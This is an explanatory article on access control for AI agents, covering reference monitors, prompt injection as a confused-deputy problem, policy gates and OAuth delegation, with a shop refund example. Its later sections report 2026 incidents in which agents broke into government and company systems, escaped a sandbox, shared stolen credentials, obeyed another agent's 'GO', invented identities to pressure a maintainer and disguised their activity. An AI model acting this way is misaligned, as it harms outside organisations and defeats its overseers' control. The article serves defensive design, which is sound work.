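# Access control for AI agents: roles, context, separation of duties and limits by origin

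## What does access control decide, and what is an AI agent to it?

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which party may do what to which resource. It governs files on a shared computer, records in a database, payments at a bank and doors in a building. RAND's *Access Controls*, an entry in a security guide, divides it into identifying the requester, verifying that identity, and granting or denying the request.

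Each decision concerns a triple of principal, action and resource. A principal is a person, program or AI agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Ana, who works for an online shop, is a principal in the shop's systems. She may read orders, edit customer records and refund up to $500. When she enters a $120 refund on an order, the refund service evaluates the triple (Ana, refund $120, that order) and permits the refund. It refuses if she tries to refund $700 or delete the order, because nobody at the shop gave her permission to do either.

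Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization decides whether that principal may do what it requests. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the two separately in its glossary and calls the principal the "unit of accountability" in a system. The refund service can authenticate Ana and still refuse her the $700. It is easy to assume that Ana chose the order and the amount because the request arrived in her signed-in session. That assumption is usually sound while Ana does her own typing, but it fails once an agent works in her session.

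Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, a principal holds only the permissions its present task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The rule is one of eight design principles in their paper, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a computer security course. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The argument is that a faulty mechanism that grants access explicitly tends to refuse a legitimate request, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty one that relies on a list of exclusions lets through a request it should refuse, which normal use may never reveal.

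### The reference monitor

Permissions have no effect unless something checks them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a component called the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson represented the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Ana's row would have "read" under orders and "edit" under customer records.

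Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the period failed the second requirement. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system ran on the program's behalf, so some accesses escaped it. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have failed the third requirement, because the operating system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

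Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation likewise requires a check on every access to every object. They also warn about schemes that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks, since the permissions may have changed.

Anderson's panel worried about hostile users who could run their own programs on a shared machine, so its model does not rely on programs behaving well. That makes the model a natural starting point for agents. The panel assumed, however, that the system authenticates every user at all times, and it left authentication outside the monitor.

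### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls or clicks, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Suppose Ana asks an agent to clear the refund queue. The program around the model assembles a text, called the context, from the developer's instructions, Ana's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a refund of $120 on a certain order. The program parses this text, calls the refund service with whatever credential it holds, and adds the service's reply to the context. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the queue is empty.

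A browser agent, which reads and operates web pages, runs on the same cycle. In the agents that Hossen (2026) studied in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, the surrounding program turned the current page into text, the model returned clicks and typing, and the program carried them out in the browser.

The model in this loop produces only text. The surrounding program acts on that text to change files or move money, so every action is first a proposal that can be checked before the program carries it out.

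If the agent works in Ana's session, its requests carry her identity, so the refund service treats them as hers and logs them under her name. The shop can tell the two apart only if it sets up delegation, in which one principal gives another the right to act for it and both remain identifiable.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Customers write the tickets in Ana's queue. The agent has to read these tickets to do its work, so their text enters the same context as Ana's request. One customer might write that the accounts team has already approved $480 on this order and that the refund should go out today. If the model acts on that sentence, the customer has succeeded with a prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the model takes as instructions.

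The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine can then never interpret the contents of the field as a command. A language model has no such division between instructions and data. Both are just text to it, and it predicts the next token, a word or fragment of one, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of its context or mark the untrusted parts, which lowers the odds of an attack succeeding, but David C thinks it very possible that no measure will ever stop such attacks completely.

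Leong (2026) argues in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that a claim of authority inside a ticket is a string of tokens written by the attacker, so the model cannot verify from the ticket alone whether the accounts team approved anything. Software outside the model, which the attacker does not control, could look up the approval.

This position is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also kept a statistics file there, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let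 the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

The operating system had applied its rules correctly. Hardy considers whether the compiler should have made its own checks, but finds no good rule for it to follow. Users have sound reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to a file in SYSX. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files there exposed, and somebody would have to extend it for each new one.

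Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own or its user's authority on an object chosen by someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that name an object and carry the right to use it.

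Ana's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It issues refunds with the authority of her session, but it takes the order and the amount from a ticket written by a customer who has no right to issue refunds. Hossen applies the same analysis to browser agents, where the signed-in session supplies the authority and a web page supplies the button to press. The agent is in some ways more vulnerable than the compiler. Tymshare's user could choose a file name, but the compiler's code fixed what happened to the file. A ticket can influence which tool the agent calls, with what arguments, and how many times.

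### Four places for a check

A check on the agent's actions can be placed in the prompt, in the program around the model, in the operating system or network beneath that program, or at the service that receives the request.

It is easy to write rules into a prompt, such as refunding no more than $500 and disregarding instructions in tickets. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well such rules hold. It gave three models 200 tasks each that invited the use of a tool outside the agent's role. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, an analytics agent received a message from a supposed chief financial officer requesting an urgent $5,000 refund, and Haiku selected the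 refund tool.

The main test forced the models to call some tool, which probably inflates these rates. Uppala also ran a separate set of 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, and allowed the models to decline. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. A prompt can therefore work well for one model and poorly for another. These were small models, and stronger ones may comply more often. Even so, the rule is only text in the model's context, and an attacker may have written other text there.

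A check on an agent's actions can be ordinary code in the program around the model. Such a component, called a policy gate, permits or refuses each action by stated rules. Uppala built one as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy withheld the descriptions of tools outside the agent's role. It also checked every call before passing it on, in case the model named a tool whose description had been withheld. The rate of forbidden calls was therefore 0% by construction, whichever model the agent used.

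*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a similar proxy and claims that it has the properties of a reference monitor. The proxy runs as a separate process that the agent cannot modify. Its four layers of rules are deterministic, so people can test each one alone. Every tool call passes through the proxy, but this depends on the installation. If an agent can also run commands on its machine, those commands may reach the network without passing through the proxy.

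The operating system can close that gap, because programs must normally send it a request to open a file or a connection. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a monitor that intercepts these requests, called system calls, while a tool is running. It can block a single harmful call and let the rest of the tool's work proceed. A fixed profile decides the common calls. A language model assesses the others by whether the task needs them and whether they are safe, and a cache reuses each decision for the rest of the run. By the principles of the 1970s, both the model and the cache are weak points, because no one can test a language model completely and a cached decision stays in force even if the agent has since read a hostile ticket.

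A monitor at this level also tracks files and connections, while the shop needs to control refunds. Unless the monitor decodes the traffic, a permitted connection to the refund service looks much the same whether the request is for $50 or $5,000. Connection rules often name a host (a named machine or service on a network) and ignore the scheme and port. Browsers use the origin, which combines a web address's scheme, host name and port. Their same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's content.

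The receiving service has the most information about the resource. Ana's refund service can look up what the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded it. Hossen compared a check at the service with a rule in the agent's prompt. A two-sentence note on a web page led agents to approve a third party's access to the user's account, or to register an outside address for the account's billing events. All 73 attack runs without a defence ended in the unauthorized action. With a prompt stating that only the user's task could authorize such access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5. The sample was small, but the rule clearly failed. When the service compared each request with what the task had named, it rejected the attack in all 70 runs, although the agents followed the note just as before. This check requires a record of the task, and Hossen's test server received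 a correct one before each run. An ordinary refund service has no such record and can tell only that Ana is signed in.

### Permitted actions and wise ones

An access check establishes whether a rule allows an action, wherever the check is placed. Leong tested a monitor outside the model that accepted only authenticated records and confined file deletions to the scope of an access token, a credential that shows what its holder may do. In 750 of 1,350 trials the record was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the monitor rejected every one. No trial deleted a file outside a token's scope, despite 83 attempts. Leong describes this as a test that deterministic code works as written, which is a weaker result than showing that it resists an inventive attacker. In 42 trials the attack came through a deputy with a valid token, and in 31 of those it caused deletions that the monitor had no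 grounds to refuse, because they were within the token's scope.

A better monitor would not have helped. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor with formal proofs for its core functions, but concedes that even this monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy. Someone has to foresee the requirement and write it down. *Kairos* (2026) doubts that anyone can do so in full, since whether an action is authorized often depends on intentions that nobody can specify beforehand. A monitor that can only answer yes or no will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The design in *Kairos* allows more time to decide by holding an agent's changes to stored data in a staging area and checking them before they take effect. This helps less with refunds, because an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it leaves the system.

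Suppose the customer who asked for $480 received the goods intact and kept them. The order is real, the amount is under Ana's limit, and the agent is working in her session at her request. Every check on principal, action and resource passes, so the shop pays $480 it doesn't owe.

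## Whose authority does an agent use?

The shop lost that $480 because the agent acted with all of Ana's authority, including her $500 refund limit. The shop could instead give the agent its own account and permissions, or use delegation, so that each request identifies both Ana and the agent. The choice affects what the refund service can check, what an auditor can prove from its log, and what the shop can revoke.

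### Borrowing the user's identity

An agent uses Ana's identity when it signs in with her password or operates a browser where she is already signed in. The refund service receives the same credential it would from Ana, so it applies her permissions. *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's account has much the same effect, because the agent can open any file the user can.

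The log will show that Ana's account issued a $480 refund at 2:05 pm. If she denies issuing it, nobody can tell from that entry whether she or the agent did. The entry doesn't provide non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action even when that party denies it. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that depend on non-repudiation.

The service might guess from the speed of the clicks that they come from a program. But existing bot detection is mainly meant to block automation and cannot validate delegation, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* points out. A shop that detected Ana's agent this way could block it, but would still have no record of what she had authorized it to do.

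The shop also cannot revoke the agent's access separately from Ana's. Ending the session stops both of them, and an agent that has her password can sign in again until she changes it. Taking away the agent's right to issue refunds takes away Ana's too. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026).

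### Giving the agent its own identity

The shop can register the agent as a principal and issue it a credential. One way to do this is SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. The refund service then authenticates the agent itself and applies the permissions the shop has given it.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the guidance calls for each agent to have a unique identity separate from human users, along with short-lived credentials and a way to halt it immediately. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a paper from an industry group, also treats agents as identities in their own right.

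Thakker would choose whose authority an agent uses based on whether it works for the business as a whole or for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers and belongs to no single employee, so he would run it only under its own identity. It could read the queue but change only the routing and labels, which would limit the harm it could do if a ticket misled it.

An auditor can now tell the agent's refunds from Ana's, as long as only the agent can use its credential. A long-lived API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, is a poor way to ensure this. NIST notes that the key works for anyone who obtains it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If several agents share one key, their log entries look identical. Binding a credential to a cryptographic key that only the agent holds makes a stolen copy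 of the credential much less useful.

Some firms keep the credential away from the agent by placing it in a proxy, which attaches it to each outgoing request. This makes a leak less likely, but Thakker warns that such a proxy is itself a confused deputy. Instructions in a ticket could lead the agent to send a harmful request, and the proxy would authenticate it. He would therefore give the proxy a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions and an allowlist of destinations.

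Giving an agent its own identity also leaves out the person who made the request. Suppose Ben, a trainee who may read orders but not issue refunds, tells the agent to refund his friend's order. The service checks only the agent's permissions and issues the refund. Ben has used the agent to do something the shop never allowed him to do, and the log shows only the agent's name. The agent could record Ben's request in a note, but the note would be only as reliable as the agent.

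The shop can disable the agent without locking Ana out, although this also stops its work for everyone else. Removing Ana's right to issue refunds doesn't affect the agent, even if she started the job.

### Delegation by token exchange

In delegation, the request carries both the agent's identity and the user's. Delegation usually builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use a service with an access token instead of the user's password. An authorization server issues the token, and the service checks it. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published an OAuth extension called Token Exchange (RFC 8693), which lets a program exchange one token for another suited to a particular use.

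For the refund queue, the exchange could run as follows:

1. Ana signs in at the shop's authorization server and approves the task. The program around the model receives a token that identifies her, called the subject token.
2. The program also holds a token that identifies the agent, called the actor token.
3. The program sends both tokens to the authorization server. It states which service it wants to call (the audience) and what kinds of action it wants to take there (the scope).
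4. The authorization server verifies the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a claim, meaning a signed statement inside the token, that names the party allowed to act for her. The server may refuse the request or grant a narrower scope.
5. If it agrees, the server returns a new token with an expiry time, and the program attaches this token to each refund request.
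6. The refund service verifies the token and checks its contents before it considers the refund.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Use at the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Look up her rights and log her name |
| Actor | The refund agent | Look up the agent's rights and log its name |
| Audience | The refund service | Reject tokens meant for other services |
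| Scope | Read orders, issue refunds | Reject other kinds of action |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Reject the token after that time |

A scope is usually a short label such as "issue refunds", with no room for an amount or an order number. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed grants. The shop could use it to write a $200 limit into the token, or keep the limit in the refund service's rules.

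RFC 8693 also permits a token with a subject but no actor. It calls this impersonation, because the service cannot distinguish the program that holds the token from the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the agent is acting on Ana's behalf. *AI Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for the open-source authorization system OpenFGA, also distinguishes acting "on behalf of" a user from acting "as" the user.

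An impersonation token is still safer than a password because it can have a narrow scope and a short life, but its log entry names only Ana. With a delegation token, an auditor can show that the authorization server allowed this agent to act for her and that someone presented the token with this request, but not that Ana wanted this refund. Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov similarly warned in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that an agent may prove it has been authenticated with a valid passkey although nobody has verified its specific intent.

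Delegation allows the most precise revocation of the three arrangements. The shop can end the agent's right to act for Ana while she keeps working and the agent keeps serving her colleagues. Revocation may not take effect at once, because RFC 8693 does not tie the validity of the agent's token to that of Ana's original token. If the shop cancels the original, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the shop's software passes the cancellation on. A 15-minute expiry keeps that delay short.

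### The intersection rule

A token that names both the agent and the person does not specify what they may do together. Thakker argues in Help Net Security that the agent may do only what it and the person are each allowed to do. The task limits the agent further, because Ana asked it only to clear a queue.

Each set of permissions can be written as the set of requests it allows. The effective permissions are then:

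Ana's rights ∩ the agent's ceiling ∩ the task's grant

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a request is allowed only if it belongs to all three sets. Ana may read orders, edit customer records and refund up to $500. The agent's ceiling, which is the same no matter who starts it, lets it read orders and refund up to $200. The task's grant covers reading and refunding the 40 orders that have tickets in the queue when Ana starts the agent. The agent can therefore read those 40 orders and issue refunds of up to $200 on them.

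The $480 refund now fails. Ana could issue it herself, but it exceeds the agent's ceiling. The agent cannot change a customer's address, since its ceiling does not include editing records, and it cannot refund a $90 order outside the 40. If Ben starts the agent, it cannot issue any refunds, because he has no right to issue them himself.

Under this rule, a customer with an honest claim for $350 must wait for Ana to handle it by hand. If the shop raises the agent's ceiling to save her that work, a dishonest customer can also obtain more.

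Suppose a customer who received a $150 order intact writes a ticket saying that it arrived broken. The order is in the queue because the customer put it there. Ana and the agent may each refund $150. If the agent believes the ticket, the refund service accepts a valid token, records both names and pays. Intersecting Ana's permissions with the agent's does not check whether the goods were broken.

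A limit on each refund also doesn't limit the total. The customer who wanted $480 might get it in three refunds of $160. A ticket that misled the agent about the whole queue could cost the shop up to $8,000 if all 40 orders were large enough. The token can't prevent this because its contents don't change when the agent uses it, so the refund service has to keep running totals for each order and each task.

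The shop must also decide when to compute the intersection. If the authorization server does it when issuing the token, a later cut in Ana's limit will have no effect until the token expires. The refund service can avoid this delay by looking up her current rights at every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires.

### Chains of agents

Agents can pass work to other agents. Suppose the refund agent asks a delivery agent to check whether parcels arrived. The program exchanges its token for a new one that still has Ana as its subject. The delivery agent becomes the actor, and the refund agent appears inside the actor claim as the previous actor. A third agent would add another layer to the actor claim.

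Each grant in such a chain should be a subset of the one before it. Ana may refund up to $500, the refund agent may refund up to $200 on 40 orders, and the delivery agent may only read the delivery status of those orders. The delivery agent therefore has no authority to issue a refund, even if someone has planted an instruction to do so in a delivery record.

The instruction may still cause a refund, because the delivery agent sends its findings as text to the refund agent, which still has the authority to issue refunds. A false report that a parcel never arrived could lead to a $150 refund even though every token in the chain was correct.

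RFC 8693 suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes, but it leaves the contents of each new token to the authorization server's policy, so authority is not guaranteed to shrink with each delegation. It also tells services to base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the server grants the delivery agent too much authority, the refund service is not supposed to use the refund agent's limits to correct the mistake.

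The user's authority often gets lost in a chain of calls because an agent switches to its own credential. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the authorization vendor Permit.io, describes an agent A that calls an agent B, which calls a service C. The service often receives only B's credential, without the user's original limits or consent. In the shop, the refund agent might ask for a refund through a payments agent that can pay out up to $5,000 under its own credential. The payment service would then apply the $5,000 limit instead of Ana's $500 limit or the refund agent's $200 limit. The post also cites a warning from the US National Security Agency that hidden chains and scattered logs make it hard to tell what caused an action.

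Passing Ana's token along unchanged would keep her name and limits, but it would hide the agents in between. It would also give each agent a token it could lose or misuse. Thakker describes every hop as a point where someone could steal the token.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent can also act for more than one principal within a task. A token from the exchange has one subject, so an agent that handles requests from Ana and Ben together needs a token for each and must use the right one for each request. The same difficulty arose with Hardy's compiler, which had two sources of authority.

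A chain that extends outside the company also needs an agreement. If the delivery records belong to an outside carrier, its authorization server normally won't accept the shop's tokens until the two firms arrange it.

### NIST's position and the state of the standards

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone, how to tie its actions back to a human authorization, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The last question applies to any task grant more open-ended than permission to issue 40 refunds. They concentrated on agents inside an enterprise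 and set aside outside agents from untrusted sources.

Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, told a conference that NIST had received about 650 responses, Biometric Update reported. He said standards are normally much more mature when this kind of project starts. Respondents disagreed over whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more of them favoured extensions.

In its August post, NIST favoured existing standards as a starting point, arguing that OAuth and SPIFFE can already support many company deployments with short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. It said agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It criticised shared credentials, long-lived keys and broad permissions as old mistakes that agents make worse. It also cautioned against relying on human approval, since people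 who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading.

On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

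The tenets are meant to work together. For example, an organisation needs delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused deputy. NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide to help close this gap. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, had described a similar problem in its March reply to NIST, saying that people and agents expect detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing.

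The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to find and call outside tools and data sources. The concept paper describes OAuth as MCP's primary method of authorization and reports that the protocol follows OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. The November 2025 revision of MCP's authorization specification requires the agent's program to state which server a token is for, and requires servers to reject tokens meant for other servers. A server that calls another service must obtain a separate token for it and may not forward the one it received.

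These rules prevent a token from passing unchanged down a chain, but authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from local settings, which may well hold a long-lived key. The specification also doesn't require an actor claim, so a valid token can identify Ana and the application without identifying the agents that handled her request.

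MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password, and so end up impersonating the user after all. The protocol's documentation advises against using the feature to request sensitive information.

Several IETF efforts address the missing parts. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization through a series of calls, which would help keep each grant within the limits of the previous one. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a program use proof of a company sign-in to get a token for another application. WIMSE covers the identity of programs that work across different systems. In August 2026, NIST still described WIMSE and the Identity Assertion grant as emerging standards, and Transaction Tokens as work in progress.

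Customers' agents are harder to accommodate. The shop can register Ana's agent and decide what it may do, but it has little control over an agent a customer sends to claim a refund. If that agent signs in with the customer's password, the shop may be unable to tell it from the customer. NIST has since brought consumer uses into its project. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on authenticators for agents that would be bound to a user's identity, though NIST described that work in August as early-stage.

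## Which assumptions about human users fail for agents?

A refund service that receives a delegation token can verify that a request comes from Ana's agent and that the agent acts for her. It then applies limits that the shop designed for employees. Ana's $500 limit has worked well partly because she is also restrained in ways that no rule mentions. She can process only so many refunds in a day, she would lose her job if she stole from the shop, and she would think it odd if she saw the same refund requested twice in a ticket. An agent may have none of these restraints.

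Ordinary access control relies on six assumptions about human users. It assumes that whoever holds a credential acts on their own intentions, and that one identity stands for one person. It assumes that people are too slow and too easily bored to make much use of permissions they don't need. It also assumes that punishment deters them, that common sense fills the gaps in the written rules, and that their duties change slowly. Three incidents in 2026 show what can happen when agents do the work instead.

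### Three incidents

In each incident, agents did things that nobody had authorized, but they gained access in different ways. Sometimes a system accepts requests from anyone, and its owner can add a permission check. Sometimes an agent uses a valid credential beyond its purpose, and the credential's owner can narrow or revoke it. Sometimes an agent gets past a control that should have stopped it. That control needs a repair, and preferably a second control behind it.

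In June, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task about government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, intending it to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It got past the portal's barriers without using a private account or password.

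OpenAI found the intrusion in August while reviewing earlier training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public, that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the access and for the company's response. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the details of that statement, which did list credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. It also named three other public bodies, and its descriptions suggest the following kinds of access:

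| Public body | What the agents retrieved | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate Medicare statistics | Barrier broken |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Valid key, left exposed, probably used beyond its purpose |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, logs and website metadata | Technically open, through a public tool that supplies credentials |
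| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | Technically open; attempts to pass its access controls failed |

The New South Wales case is a borderline one, since the tool's designers may never have meant visitors to read its logs.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved all three kinds of access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents look for weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got out of their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report attributes the escape to previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with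 other agents. Agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, ran code on 41 workers in its production system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's agent entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI calls this an exploit, but the application may have been technically open. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published a service on which anyone on the internet could run code (quoted in Willison 2026).

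The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against dangerous use. The agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything to act online. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

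In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent's internet connection was open, but its use of accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub broke the site's terms. It also bypassed some of GitHub's network restrictions, so part of the episode counts as a broken barrier.

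All three incidents took place during training or testing with reduced safeguards. They show what agents can do, but not how often agents would do it in an ordinary workplace. AISI is also still unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### The holder's own intentions

Authentication attributes a request to Ana, even when the request may have originated with a customer who wrote a ticket. The July incident shows that a request can also originate with another agent.

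OpenAI's agents were using the package service as a message board. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because its task did not cover harm to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although nobody had authorized the sender to approve the attack. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

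Such training may well reduce the problem, but the refund service cannot verify from a request whether the training worked. It still needs a reliable record of the task, such as a signed list of the orders Ana assigned. Her click on a consent screen is weak evidence of her approval if the agent can click for her.

### One identity for one person

Many controls rely on each account belonging to a different person. A shop might allow each account 20 refunds a day. If it runs ten copies of its refund agent under separate accounts, the copies can issue 200 refunds a day, and a ticket that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Requiring two approvers to agree also gives less protection when both are copies of the same agent, because the same input may mislead both.

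Giving all the copies one account can also let them communicate when they are meant to work alone. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package service by design. The agents used it to leave notes for one another, which OpenAI says required no vulnerability. They could then pass on discoveries and continue one another's work.

An agent can also create identities, as one did when it invented supporters for its malicious code. In AISI's tests, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them after the run that created the accounts had ended.

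A new model can also take over an existing identity. When an employee leaves, her successor normally gets a new account, and somebody decides what it may do. When a supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, the account and its permissions can stay the same. Something similar happened at AISI, which had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

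The shop could issue a separate credential for each run that expires when the run ends. It could also count refunds across all copies of the agent working for Ana, and include the model version in the agent's identity. If the version changed, the agent would then lose the right to issue refunds until somebody had tested the new model.

### Limited pace and patience

Employees often have permissions they hardly use. Ana can open any customer's record, but reading them all would take months and she has no reason to try. An agent with the same permission could copy them all in an afternoon, so the shop can no longer assume that an unused permission is harmless.

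Logs that somebody reads the next morning may also come too late to stop an agent. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began.

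An agent's patience may matter as much as its speed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. In many cases this belief kept them working on the intrusion for days.

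AISI likewise suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A shop that runs an agent should remove permissions the agent doesn't need, even if Ana has had them for years without causing harm. It can also stop the agent automatically when the refund service's running totals for a task reach a cap. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. A refund agent that hands a difficult ticket to Ana should likewise count as having done its job.

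### Fear of punishment

Audit logs discourage misuse because employees know that someone may read them. Ana could refund a friend's order, but she might lose her job if someone noticed it in the log. An agent has no wages or freedom to lose. Its operator can retrain it or switch it off, but we can't assume that this threat will deter it the way the threat of dismissal deters Ana.

The incidents don't test this directly, since nobody threatened the agents, but they show that recognising a rule did not always make an agent follow it. One of OpenAI's agents described an action against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", yet stayed focused on solving its task. When someone challenged the malicious code in AISI's tests, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A person who did the same would be risking more than the agent did.

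To enforce the law, authorities have to find a person or company to hold responsible. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. In the Medicare case, Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

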